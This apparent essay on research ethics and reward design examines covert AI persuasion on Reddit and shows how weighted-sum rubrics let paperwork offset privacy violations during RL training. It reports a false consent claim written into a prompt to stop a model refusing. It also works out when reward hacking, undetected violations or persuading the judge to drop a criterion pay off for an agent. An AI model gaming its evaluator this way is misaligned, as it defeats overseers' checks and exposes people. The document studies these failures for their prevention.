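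### Why paperwork cannot make up for a breach

The case against offsetting a violation with paperwork has three premises:

1. The researcher owes the duty to particular people.
2. Paperwork does those people little or no good.
3. A researcher can settle a duty to particular people only by giving them what they are due, obtaining their release or making amends to them.

If all three are true, paperwork cannot settle the duty.

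The first premise fits confidentiality well. A student can release the agent from its promise by telling it to use her name, but her classmates cannot do so on her behalf. The premise fits some safety duties less well. A rule against releasing a dangerous virus protects whoever would have caught it, and nobody can list those people in advance. That hardly helps the researcher, though, because nobody can agree to accept something else in place of that protection.

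Whether the second premise holds depends on the document. Preregistrations and ethics statements mainly help readers and do almost nothing for a student whose name is already online. A consent form can help her more, since it may explain the risks and give a contact for complaints, but it does not undo the leak.

The argument depends most on its third premise, which is also the easiest to dispute. A utilitarian, who judges conduct by the total good and bad it produces, would reject it, because enough benefit to strangers could outweigh the harm to the students. Yet even a utilitarian should doubt that an extra ethics statement could outweigh that harm, since it produces so little good. People who disagree about the third premise can therefore still agree that boilerplate doesn't offset a violation. They disagree when the benefit is large, such as a discovery that saves lives.

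Philosophers have examined offsetting more generally. In *Moral Offsetting* (2019), Foerster asks whether good actions can offset bad ones much as people offset carbon emissions, for example when a meat eater donates to an animal charity. In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* (2022), Barry and Cullity consider someone who performs one action that creates an excessive risk of harm and another that reduces the risk by a corresponding amount. They conclude that this pairing sometimes, but not always, makes the whole course of conduct permissible.

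In research, it helps to distinguish cancelling a harm from doing good elsewhere. If the agent uploads the students' answers to a public server and deletes them before anyone can reach them, the deletion removes the danger the upload created. Filing a preregistration does not change the chance that a stranger will read the answers.

### Balancing within a requirement

Research ethics allows benefits to some people to justify risks to others, which looks like offsetting. The Belmont Report, issued by a US national commission in 1979, underlies American rules on human research. It calls for weighing the risks to participants against the benefits to them and to society. A drug trial, for example, may expose volunteers to side effects for the sake of future patients. By the same reasoning, the value of a study on student drug use might seem to justify some loss of privacy.

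The reply is that this weighing settles only one of several questions. Under the US regulation 45 CFR 46.111, a review board may approve a study only if it finds that all of the listed requirements are satisfied. The main ones are:

1. The study minimizes risks to participants.
2. The remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge.
3. The selection of participants is equitable.
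4. The researchers will seek informed consent, to the extent that the consent rules require it.
5. They will document that consent, unless the board properly waives documentation.
6. Where appropriate, they will monitor the data to keep participants safe.
7. Where appropriate, they will protect participants' privacy and the confidentiality of the data.

The second requirement weighs risks against benefits. The student survey might easily meet it if the findings would improve addiction treatment, but a plan to publish the names would still fail the seventh. Exceeding one requirement does not make up for failing another. Some research funders similarly keep ethics separate from merit scores.

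Emanuel, Wendler and Grady propose a similar structure in *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* (2000). Their seven requirements are social or scientific value, scientific validity, fair selection of participants, a favourable balance of risks and benefits, independent review, informed consent, and respect for participants. They hold that a study must fulfil all seven to be ethical and needs nothing more. The balance of risks and benefits is again one item on the list. They treat independent review and consent as procedures that other arrangements can sometimes replace, for example when a patient in an emergency cannot speak.

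Exceptions to consent follow the same pattern. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, described the conditions for an exception as boxes to check. The study must carry only the sort of risk people face in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge must be valuable enough to justify waiving consent. Afterwards, the researchers must tell participants what happened and why, and let them withdraw their data. Research in a community also needs permission from whoever is responsible for that community, such as a school's administration. Valuable knowledge satisfies only one of these conditions, so it doesn't excuse a failure to meet the others.

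Deception can meet such conditions. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of covert influence by chatbots, a review board approved the design, and participants consented to the procedures before they talked to a model with an undisclosed incentive. At the end, the researchers revealed the incentive and the study's purpose, and participants could ask questions.

This reply is limited because "reasonable" and "minimal" leave room for judgement, and a committee that badly wants the results may persuade itself that the risk is low. The Belmont Report also gives no fixed ranking of its three principles (respect for persons, beneficence and justice), so committees still have to weigh them when they conflict. Separate requirements make it harder for a committee to overlook a breach in an important study, but only if it assesses each requirement honestly.

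### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested covert AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million users where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. A user who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". The forum's moderators told users about the experiment on 26 April 2025 (CMV Mod Team, *META*, 2025).

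The researchers' draft abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), says they randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, language models saw only the post. In the second, a model they had trained on successful comments wrote in the forum's usual style. In the personalized condition, a model first read up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments and inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, so that the reply could use these details. The system drafted sixteen candidate replies, a language-model judge chose one through a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account posted it.

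The study had substantial safeguards on paper. According to the abstract, the university's ethics committee approved the study, the researchers preregistered it, and one of them reviewed every comment for harmful or unethical content. The researchers also told the moderators about the study afterwards, citing an approval number.

The university described its review differently. In a statement to 404 Media, reported in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a spokesperson said that the committee had considered the study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The spokesperson added that such assessments are recommendations and not legally binding. The researchers nevertheless broke the forum's ban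 on undisclosed AI comments, for which they later apologized.

The moderators also allege that the committee had authorized "values based arguments" and that the researchers switched to personalized ones without consulting it again. In The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), the university describes the wider project as research on polarization in "value-based political discourse", which partly fits the allegation but does not confirm that the change went unreviewed.

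The users did not know that they were in an experiment, that they were arguing with machine-written comments or that a model might have profiled them. Some accounts claimed experiences no model could have had. One posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a trauma counsellor and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

In the profiling prompt, which 404 Media also published, the researchers told the model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data" and that it should not worry about ethics or privacy. The users had given no such consent. The researchers may have added the false claim to stop the model from refusing, but a judge that read only the text of the run could mistake it for evidence of consent.

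The preregistration did not protect the users either. The researchers said that they had personalized replies using only broad demographic attributes and that a two-step process protected privacy. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* found that this account did not fully match the preregistration, whose instructions told the AI to use personal information to make its arguments more persuasive. The preregistration therefore made the profiling easier for outsiders to detect, but its effect on the people profiled was at best indirect.

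#### The researchers' defence

The researchers argued that malicious actors could already use the same technology to manipulate elections, so the public needed to know how well it worked. Earlier experiments had often paid participants, who knew they were in a study and might behave differently. On this view, asking for consent would have prevented the researchers from observing people who didn't know they were being studied. They also said that the ethics committee had accepted that prior consent was impractical, and that their 13 working accounts had posted a negligible share of the forum's comments. In a comment that appears in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, they concluded that the potential benefits of the research "substantially outweigh its risks".

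The argument about realism gave the researchers a reasonable case on Hurst's question about alternative methods. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum, but that method cannot show whether a person changes their mind in a live discussion. An experiment like *The Hidden Puppet Master* also cannot fully reproduce the situation of people who don't know they are in a study.

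Researchers can, however, study covert persuasion without using somebody else's forum. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to chatbot conditions. In one, a custom chatbot quietly argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had shifted attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Participants talked with a chatbot rather than debating in public, so the results do not answer the Zurich team's question, but they do suggest that the case for urgency needed more support than the general danger of AI persuasion.

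The defence is much weaker on the other requirements. Hurst thought posing as a trauma therapist had probably taken the study out of the low-risk category. She would have required the moderators' permission and a debriefing that let users withdraw their data, though she admitted she might not have foreseen the false identities. The moderators said they would have refused permission, but the likelihood of refusal does not excuse the failure to ask.

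The profiling is also hard to defend as necessary. Personalized comments earned a delta 18% of the time (95% CI 13–25%) and generic ones 17% (12–23%), compared with 3% for ordinary human comments. The generic condition alone could have tested whether AI can persuade unsuspecting people, without inferring anyone's ethnicity or politics. The researchers could not have known in advance that personalization would make little difference, and that finding is informative, but a board applying the American requirement to minimize risks would have had good reason to ask whether the personalized condition was worth including.

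#### The response and the people wronged

After the moderators complained, the faculty's ethics commission investigated and formally warned the principal investigator. It also told the moderators that suppressing publication would be disproportionate because the project "yields important insights" and its risks were minimal. The commission could consistently fault the researchers and still value the data, because whether to publish a finished study is a different question from whether anyone should have run it. Its decision therefore only resembles offsetting. Its claim that the risks were minimal is harder to accept, given the false trauma stories.

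The university promised stricter review and coordination with online communities before future experiments. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, it later said that the lead researcher had left in September, before the experiment began, and that the researchers were responsible. Swissinfo also reported that the canton's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation. The researchers decided not to publish and issued a "full and deeply felt apology". Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced formal legal demands against the university and the research team.

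The experiment wronged several groups. The researchers owed the users who received AI replies a choice about taking part, and owed those they profiled some control over the use of their histories. They also owed the moderators respect for the forum's rules. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes a Bluesky post in which Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they did not. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the released AI comments, argues that rules focused on individual consent can overlook harm to a community. Even if every user who received a reply had agreed, other members might have lost confidence in the forum.

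On the three-grade scale, the profiling was at least a recoverable lapse, and publishing the profiles would have made it a serious breach. The false accounts of sexual violence belong in the highest grade because a reader may have shared a painful experience in response, and no later apology can undo that exchange. The number of users affected is unknown, and neither the commission nor its critics cited any measurement of their distress.

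## How a weighted sum lets easy criteria make up for a violation

A rubric that gives points for ethics paperwork would have credited the Zurich experiment for its approval and preregistration, regardless of what the researchers did to the forum's users. A hypothetical study makes it easier to see when such points only hide a violation and when they give an agent a reason to commit one.

Suppose an AI research agent studies a forum where patients discuss stopping their medication. It collects posts, analyses them and publishes a report with a data file. The rubric has 20 points, and three runs score as follows:

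| Criterion | Points available | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research quality | 8 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Identities protected | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Preregistration | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Consent wording | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ethics statement | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Data statement | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AI-use disclosure | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Limitations section | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 14 | 17 |

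"Identities protected" means nobody can tell from the report or the data file who wrote a post. The six criteria below it are presence criteria worth 8 points in all, and an agent can satisfy them by writing six short documents. In run B, the agent writes all six, but its data file lists the username beside every post. This is a serious breach, because some patients' friends or colleagues will recognize the names. The usernames also let other researchers trace each quotation to its source, so the judge gives B one more point for quality than the other runs.

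B loses 4 points for exposing the patients, but it gets 5 more than A for documents and 1 more for quality, so it finishes 2 points ahead. Someone who saw only the totals would choose the study that exposed the patients. A's missing documents are faults too, but they do much less damage. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, describe the same weakness in weighted sums, which treat all gains as interchangeable and so let extras offset a failure on something essential.

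Although the weighted sum can hide a violation, in this simple case it still favours good conduct. C has the same six documents as B but scores 3 points higher, because publishing the patients' usernames gains B 1 point for quality and loses it 4 for protection. The agent can earn the paperwork points whether or not it publishes the usernames, so those points give it no reason to publish them. Comparing B with A gives the opposite impression.

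### Weights as exchange rates

Decision theorists have long studied this kind of offsetting, which they call compensation. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, examined scores that combine many statistics into one number, such as rankings of countries by competitiveness. The people who build these scores usually give the largest weight to whatever they consider most important. Munda and Nardo show that in a weighted sum a weight means something else:

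$$S_{jr}=\frac{w_j}{w_r}$$

Here $w_j$ and $w_r$ are the weights of criteria $j$ and $r$, and $S_{jr}$ is how far the score on $r$ must rise to make up for losing one unit on $j$. In the forum rubric, protecting the patients has the same weight as consent wording, an ethics statement and a data statement together.

Munda and Nardo say that the consistent way to set such weights is to compare two cases and adjust one until they seem equally good. A designer who set the forum rubric's weights this way would have to consider a study that protects its patients but lacks those three documents equal to an otherwise identical study that has the documents but exposes the patients. Few people would accept that. A designer who chose a weight of 4 probably meant only that protection matters much more than an ethics statement.

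The exchange rate also depends on the scale of measurement. Munda and Nardo give the example of an index that trades protected species against national income, where the weights have to change if income is expressed per person. The forum rubric, which gives protection a weight of 4, has the same problem. If the judge scores protection by the share of patients who remain anonymous, exposing one of 400 patients lowers the total score by 0.01 points, and exposing 100 lowers it by 1 point, the same as leaving out the limitations section. If the judge scores protection as all or nothing, exposing the first patient lowers the total by 4 points.

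*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* identifies a related problem with judges that give graded scores. Even a judge that always scores good runs above bad ones may separate them widely on one criterion and narrowly on another, so criteria with equal weights contribute unequally. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 for proper protection and 0.6 for a data file that replaces the usernames but keeps quotations anyone can find with a search engine. The difference is worth 1.2 points, less than the 2 points for consent wording.

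Compensation is often harmless. For example, a good limitations section can reasonably make up for a thin AI-use disclosure. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) accepts compensation between purely economic indicators, but advises against a weighted sum if the analyst decides that economic gains cannot make up for environmental damage. Munda and Nardo point out that in a sustainability index built as a sum, economic growth can substitute for any amount of environmental destruction. The forum rubric limits compensation a little because only 16 points are available elsewhere, but B needs only a few of them to overtake A.

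### When a violation pays

C beats B partly because the judge notices the usernames. Suppose instead that the judge reads the report and opens the data file only one time in five. B scores 14 when the judge finds the usernames and 18 when it does not, because it then gets the 4 points for protection as well. Its expected score is

$$0.2\times14+0.8\times18=17.2$$

which is slightly more than C's 17. In general, a violation pays when

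$$g>p\,w$$

where $g$ is what the violation gains on other criteria, $p$ is the chance that the judge detects it and $w$ is the weight it loses if detected. Here $g$ is 1 and $w$ is 4, so publishing the usernames pays whenever the judge detects them less than a quarter of the time. Poor detection is not enough by itself. If the usernames added nothing to the quality score, B would expect 16.2 and C would still win.

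False alarms also help the violator. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of careful runs for exposing someone, C's expected score falls to 16.8. The agent then compares the gain with $(p-q)w$, where $q$ is the rate of false alarms. A judge that flags careful and careless runs equally often does not deter violations, even if it catches half of them.

A pass mark can remove the deterrent even with perfect detection. Suppose a developer accepts any run that scores at least 12. A, B and C all pass, and C's 3-point lead over B no longer matters. An agent that finds it slow or difficult to remove identifying details has no reason to do it, because it can pass anyway. The agent keeps any time or quality it gains by leaving the details in, although the pass mark doesn't reward the exposure itself.

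### Limited effort goes to the cheapest points

The points for paperwork gave the agent no reason to put patients at risk, because it could write the documents and still protect them. It would have a reason if it lacked the time to do both. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* explains the incentive with a medical example in which a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care can earn as many points as a reminder to stay hydrated. The model may lack the clinical reasoning that the decision requires, but it can add the reminder with almost no effort.

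The forum study can show how a limit on steps changes the best strategy. Suppose each of the six documents takes one step, each point of research quality takes two, and protecting identities takes ten, because the agent has to remove names, rewrite searchable quotations and check the result.

| Work | Steps | Points | Points per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six documents | 6 | 8 | 1.33 |
| One point of research quality | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
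| Protecting identities | 10 | 4 | 0.40 |

With 18 steps, the agent does best by producing B. It writes the six documents, spends the other 12 steps on quality and scores 14. If it protects the patients instead, it has two steps left for quality after the documents and scores 13. With 26 steps it can produce C and score 17, while no run that exposes the patients can score more than 16. The two strategies tie at 24 steps, so the agent has an incentive to expose the patients only below that budget, and a developer could remove the incentive by allowing more steps.

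Real training often includes a limit of this kind. Yu and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about images and gave zero reward to any response over the maximum length, which was 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by default. An agent under such a rule has to choose whether to spend tokens on writing another document or on checking its data.

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, developed a general theory of this problem for employees, in which pay affects how workers divide their attention as well as how hard they work. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers might work harder, but they might also neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and other things the tests don't measure.

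In one version of the model, a worker has a measured task and an unmeasured one. If the employer can measure the first task without error, the best bonus for it is

$$\alpha_1=B_1-B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are how much a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks is worth to the employer. The fraction $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is how much effort the worker takes away from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. Suppose a unit of effort is worth 1 on documents and 4 on careful data handling, and each extra unit on documents takes half a unit away from data handling. The best bonus for documents is then 1 − 4 × 0.5 = −1, so the employer should discourage work on documents even though it has some value.

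Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that it can be best to offer no bonus at all. In their example, a builder divides time between finishing on schedule, which the homeowner can measure, and attention to detail, which the homeowner cannot. The builder will willingly work a certain amount for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how the time is divided. But if the contract offers any bonus for punctuality, however small, the builder earns more by spending every hour on punctuality. The proof assumes that a job with no attention to detail is worthless to the homeowner, so a fixed fee is better than any such bonus.

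The same reasoning suggests giving fewer points for paperwork. If the forum rubric gave nothing for documents, an agent with 18 steps could score 8 either by spending 16 steps on quality or by protecting the patients and spending the remaining eight steps on quality. The violation would no longer raise the agent's score, but it wouldn't lower it either. However, the agent would have no incentive to write a preregistration or explain the study to participants.

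The analogy with employment has limits. The builder takes some care over detail without a bonus, and a language model may likewise bring some care for privacy from earlier training. But a fixed wage has no useful equivalent in reinforcement learning, because the algorithm would have nothing to reinforce if every run received the same reward. The forum study also differs in that its rubric partly measures protection, giving it 4 points.

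Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI agents and cover the case of a criterion that the rubric includes but underweights. They assume that an agent has a fixed amount of effort and is guided partly by the evaluation and partly by the developer's real aims, which it has absorbed to some degree. For each aspect of quality, they define a distortion index:

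$$D_i=\lambda\,\frac{r_i}{w_i}+(1-\lambda)$$

Here $w_i$ is the aspect's real importance, $r_i$ is its weight in the evaluation (zero if the evaluation omits it), and $\lambda$ is how strongly the evaluation guides the agent. An index below 1 indicates too little effort on an aspect the evaluation covers, and an index above 1 indicates too much. For example, suppose $\lambda$ is 0.8 and protecting identities deserves half of the total weight but gets a fifth. Its index is 0.52. If an ethics statement deserves 1% and gets 5%, its index is 4.2. A duty the rubric omits, such as storing private messages securely, has an index of 0.2. The agent neglects protecting identities, though less than it neglects secure storage.

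These predictions come from a mathematical argument, not an experiment. Ranking aspects by the index also assumes that effort is equally productive on all of them, but writing an ethics statement is far easier than making quotations unsearchable. More fundamentally, Wang and Huang describe the developer's real aims as a weighted sum too. In their main model, enough good work elsewhere can make up for neglecting the patients even by the developer's own standards, and the agent's only mistake is to give the aspects the wrong relative weights. Their theory can explain why an agent skimps on protection, but it does not capture the view that nothing else can make up for failing to protect patients.

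### How comparing runs can reinforce a violation

The GRPO algorithm calculates each run's advantage relative to the others in its group, so the same violation can be rewarded in one group and penalized in another. In a group of three As and one B, the average score is 12.5. B is 1.5 points above the average and has an advantage of about +1.7, while each A has an advantage of about −0.6. In a group of three Cs and one B, the average is 16.25, and B's advantage is about −1.7.

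In Yu and colleagues' version of GRPO, every token of a response receives the same advantage. So in the group with three As, training makes everything B did more likely, including writing the consent form and publishing the usernames. The algorithm has no information about which of these choices earned the points.

This mistake may cancel out over many groups. Suppose a group contains A, B, C and a fourth run that exposes the patients, earns 6 for quality and has only the preregistration and limitations section, for a total of 9. The group average is 13. B is 1 point above average and the fourth run is 4 below, so the two runs that expose patients are on average 1.5 points below the group average. In this group, exposure is equally common with and without full paperwork, and training discourages it overall.

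The danger is greater when violations and paperwork occur together, as they would if an agent skipped protection and used the saved steps to write documents. A group might then contain mostly As and Bs, with hardly any Cs. Training would favour the Bs and make both the documents and the exposure more common.

This effect should weaken once the agent writes all six documents in every run. The paperwork then adds 8 points to every score and cancels out of the comparison, leaving exposure's 1-point gain and 4-point loss. But by then the agent may rarely protect anyone, so training has few examples of better conduct to reinforce.

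### Violations that cost nothing extra

Some rubrics deduct points for bad conduct and then raise any negative total to zero, as the formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does. Suppose the forum rubric drops the protection criterion and deducts 8 points for each serious violation. A run with B's quality and paperwork has 14 points before deductions. Publishing usernames lowers its score to 6, and contacting patients against the forum's rules then lowers it to −2, which the rubric raises to 0. If the agent also publishes private messages, its score is still 0.

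An agent whose score has already reached zero has no incentive to stop committing violations. If several runs in a group score zero, the algorithm also treats one with two violations the same as one with ten. Removing the floor would restore the difference, but a run that scored −50 would then greatly increase the group's standard deviation, and dividing by it would make the differences among the other runs very small.

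The original forum rubric has a similar floor inside a single criterion. If protection is scored all or nothing, an agent that publishes one username loses all 4 points, and publishing the other 399 doesn't lower its score further. An agent that expects to lose those points might as well publish the complete file, especially if a fuller dataset earns a higher quality mark.

### Giving protection a larger weight

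The obvious repair is to make protection worth more. A weight of 7 would put A ahead of B by 15 to 14. But a run with perfect quality and all the paperwork could still expose the patients and score 16. To guarantee that every run that protects the patients beats every run that doesn't, the weight must exceed the sum of all the others:

$$w>8+2+2+1+1+1+1=16$$

If the criterion for protecting identities has a weight of 17, a run that meets only that criterion scores 17 out of 33, while a run that exposes identities can score at most 16.

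A weight this large also removes some of the incentives described above. Publishing the usernames now raises the expected score only if the judge detects them less than 1 time in 17, or about 6%. Protecting identities earns 1.7 points per step, more than any other work in the table, so an agent with few steps would do it first. But the judge's mistakes now have a larger effect. A 5% rate of false alarms lowers a careful run's score by 0.85 points on average, almost as much as losing a point of research quality. A run can also earn the 17 points by collecting no posts, since it then has nobody to expose.

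Only one criterion can have this guarantee. Suppose the rubric also protects people from unwanted contact, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the two duties and a total of $R$ for everything else. For each duty to outrank all other criteria combined, both of these would have to hold:

$$w_1>w_2+R \quad\text{and}\quad w_2>w_1+R$$

Two duties, such as protecting patients' identities and avoiding unwanted contact with them, cannot each outweigh everything else in a rubric combined. If their weights are $a$ and $b$ and the other criteria total $R$, this would require $a>b+R$ and $b>a+R$. Adding these inequalities gives $0>2R$, which is impossible when the rubric contains anything else of positive weight. The designer can only rank the duties, so that each outweighs the other criteria and all lower-ranked duties combined. If the other criteria total 16 points, avoiding unwanted contact could have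 17 and protecting identities 34. Each further duty would need roughly double the weight of the one before, so a fifth would need 272. Even with two duties, a run that protects identities but harasses the patients could score 50 out of 67, or about 75%.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) offers a way to check for this problem before training. It defines "failure score retention" as the largest share of the score that a response can keep after failing exactly one core criterion and satisfying all the others. Core criteria are those that a panel of experts endorses. If protecting identities is the core criterion, the original forum rubric has a retention of 16/20, or 80%. Giving that criterion a weight of 17 reduces retention to 48%, and reducing it to 10% would take a weight of 144. Even if every expert accepts the order of importance in the weights,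 a response can therefore keep most of its score after a serious breach.

Many rubrics use a much narrower range of weights. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, instructed its rubric writers to use a scale from −3 to +3. A criterion "without which the response is fundamentally flawed" has a weight of 3, and a "nice-to-have" detail has a weight of 1, so four such details outweigh a critical criterion. An error that makes the response actively harmful or deeply unethical deducts 3 points, which the response can recover by satisfying one critical criterion. With equal weights, even two minor criteria can outweigh an essential one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the example of points for style outweighing factual correctness.

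Weights can also change during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) observes that fixed weights keep rewarding criteria the model already meets and give no extra emphasis to those it keeps failing. Its method groups criteria by severity, from "nice-to-have" to "contraindication" (something the response must avoid), and regularly shifts weight towards the groups with more errors. In the forum study, this could move weight from the documents criterion to the protection criterion once every run contained the documents. It would work only if the judge detected the exposures, because otherwise the agent would appear to meet the protection criterion already. The score would also still be a sum, so easy criteria could still offset a violation. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, reweighting the criteria did not repair the trained medical model.

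### Setting the pass mark high enough

A pass mark of 12 let B through, but a higher one can prevent points for easy criteria from offsetting a violation. An agent can earn at most 16 points without protecting the patients, so with a pass mark of 17, every accepted run must have the 4 points for protection. C scores exactly 17 and passes. A protected the patients but fails because it lacks documents.

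The pass mark becomes impractical when the designer wants to enforce more than one criterion, because it must be higher than the total minus the weight of the lightest compulsory criterion. If preregistration is also compulsory, the mark must be above 18, and C fails despite meeting both compulsory criteria. If the one-point AI-use disclosure is compulsory as well, the mark must be 20, and an agent that includes the disclosure still fails if it loses any of the 8 points for research quality.

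Combining a large weight with a suitable pass mark works better. With 17 points for protection and a pass mark of 25 out of 33, A passes with 25 and C with 30, while B fails with 14. A run that protects the patients but earns fewer than 8 points for everything else also fails. In effect, the weight and pass mark make protecting the patients a requirement for passing, which the designer could state more simply as a separate rule.

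### How extra criteria dilute protection

A designer can weaken protection without changing its weight. Suppose the designer wants more detailed paperwork and replaces the 2-point preregistration criterion with six 1-point items, such as the hypothesis, sample size and exclusion rules. They also split the consent wording into six 1-point items. Paperwork is now worth 16 points instead of 8, and the rubric totals 28 points.

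| | Original rubric | After splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of points for protection | 20% | 14% |
| Run A | 60% | 57% |
| Run B | 70% | 79% |
| Run C | 85% | 89% |
| Weight needed for protection to outrank everything else | above 16 | above 24 |

These figures assume that each run's documents contain all the new items. B's lead over A grows from 10 percentage points to 21, although neither run has changed. The new items may improve the documents, but together they make it easier to offset the exposure.

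The OECD warns that equal weights can have the same effect in composite indicators, because a topic with more indicators gets more of the total weight. Indicators that largely measure the same thing also cause double counting. In the forum rubric, one paragraph about data storage might earn points three times for the same promise, by satisfying the data statement, part of the consent wording and part of the ethics statement.

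*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, avoids this by fixing the weight of each category in advance. It has 129 criteria, and adding checks to a category makes each one count for less but leaves the category's total weight unchanged. A forum rubric designed this way could give 40% to quality, 20% to protection and 40% to documents, however many items each contained.

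The choice of categories still matters. If the designer put protection and documents into one ethics category worth 60%, protection would start with a third of that category, or 20% of the total. After the split, it would have 4 of the category's 20 points, or 12% of the total. Even with three separate categories, a run could make up for failing on protection by earning the 40% for documents.

Criteria that do not apply to every study create another loophole. Deducting points for missing photo permissions would be unfair if a study has no photographs, so a rubric may remove such items from both the points earned and the points available. Suppose protection accounts for 4 of a rubric's 20 points, with one point each for usernames, searchable quotations, photographs and private messages. If the forum has no photographs or private messages, protection falls to 2 points out of 18, or from 20%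 to 11% of the total. *MBABench-2.0* has 36 criteria that apply only to some tasks, and it keeps a category's total weight fixed when some of them drop out. Under that rule, the two remaining protection items would share the full 20%.

The greatest risk is that the agent persuades the judge to remove the protection criterion. B's report could claim that the posts are public and there are no identities to protect. If the judge accepts this, B scores 14 points out of 16, or 87.5%, and beats C's 85%. The claim is false, because readers can link the posts to particular patients, but the agent can make it in one sentence, and accepting it removes the violation from the score. The judge should therefore decide whether the criterion applies by looking at the data the agent collected, not the agent's description of it.

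## Experiments on rubrics that add up points

The forum study is hypothetical, but two experiments show what language models learn when they are trained with a rubric that adds up points. Both tested medical advice, not research ethics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared several ways of combining the same criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues examined which criteria a model learns to satisfy. In both experiments, the rubric score rose during training while other measures of quality fell, but the papers give conflicting explanations for this.

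### Coverage rose and appropriateness fell

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used the open language models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, training separate copies for medicine, science, dialogue and writing. Each copy went through 300 steps of GRPO with eight answers per prompt and a weighted sum as the reward. One judge scored the answers during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from a different model family, evaluated the finished models. The main results average three training runs.

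For medicine, the researchers took two measurements on HealthBench, a public collection of health conversations with marking criteria. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation, and resembles the score that training rewards. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practising clinicians wrote and that the researchers kept out of training. These criteria measure whether the answer gets the decision right for the particular user, for example by stating clearly that the user needs emergency care.

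Training raised the 4B model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the 4B training and tested the model along the way, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 23.8, with most of the drop (to 35.9) in the first 50 steps.

On average, answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria. One criterion was to avoid distracting the user from an emergency referral with too many words.

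These results depend on a language model's ratings of medical advice, so the researchers checked the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in several ways. It agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement), though it did worse on complex answers. Two judges also compared answers without seeing any rubric. When their preferences were consistent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna chose it 94% of the time. But a judge related to the one used in training found a loss of only 8 points in appropriateness, against 28 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The checks therefore give good evidence that the advice got worse after training, but much weaker evidence of how much.

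### Testing the incentive before training

The researchers also tested whether the reward itself created the incentive. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale.

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
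| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 |

The paraphrase shows roughly how much the score moves when nothing important has changed. Compared with that, deleting the key recommendation did not detectably lower the score. If the effects add up, an answer that loses its key recommendation and gains one undiscussed item would score about 6 points higher overall. This kind of offsetting was possible before the model had learned anything.

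The needless test, by contrast, lost the model no points because no criterion forbade it. A rubric can therefore tolerate bad advice either because other points make up for it or because nobody wrote a criterion against it. The two papers disagree about which fault matters more.

### Changing the sum and leaving the criteria alone

To find the cause of the fall in appropriateness, the researchers retrained the 4B medical model with one thing changed at a time.

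| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
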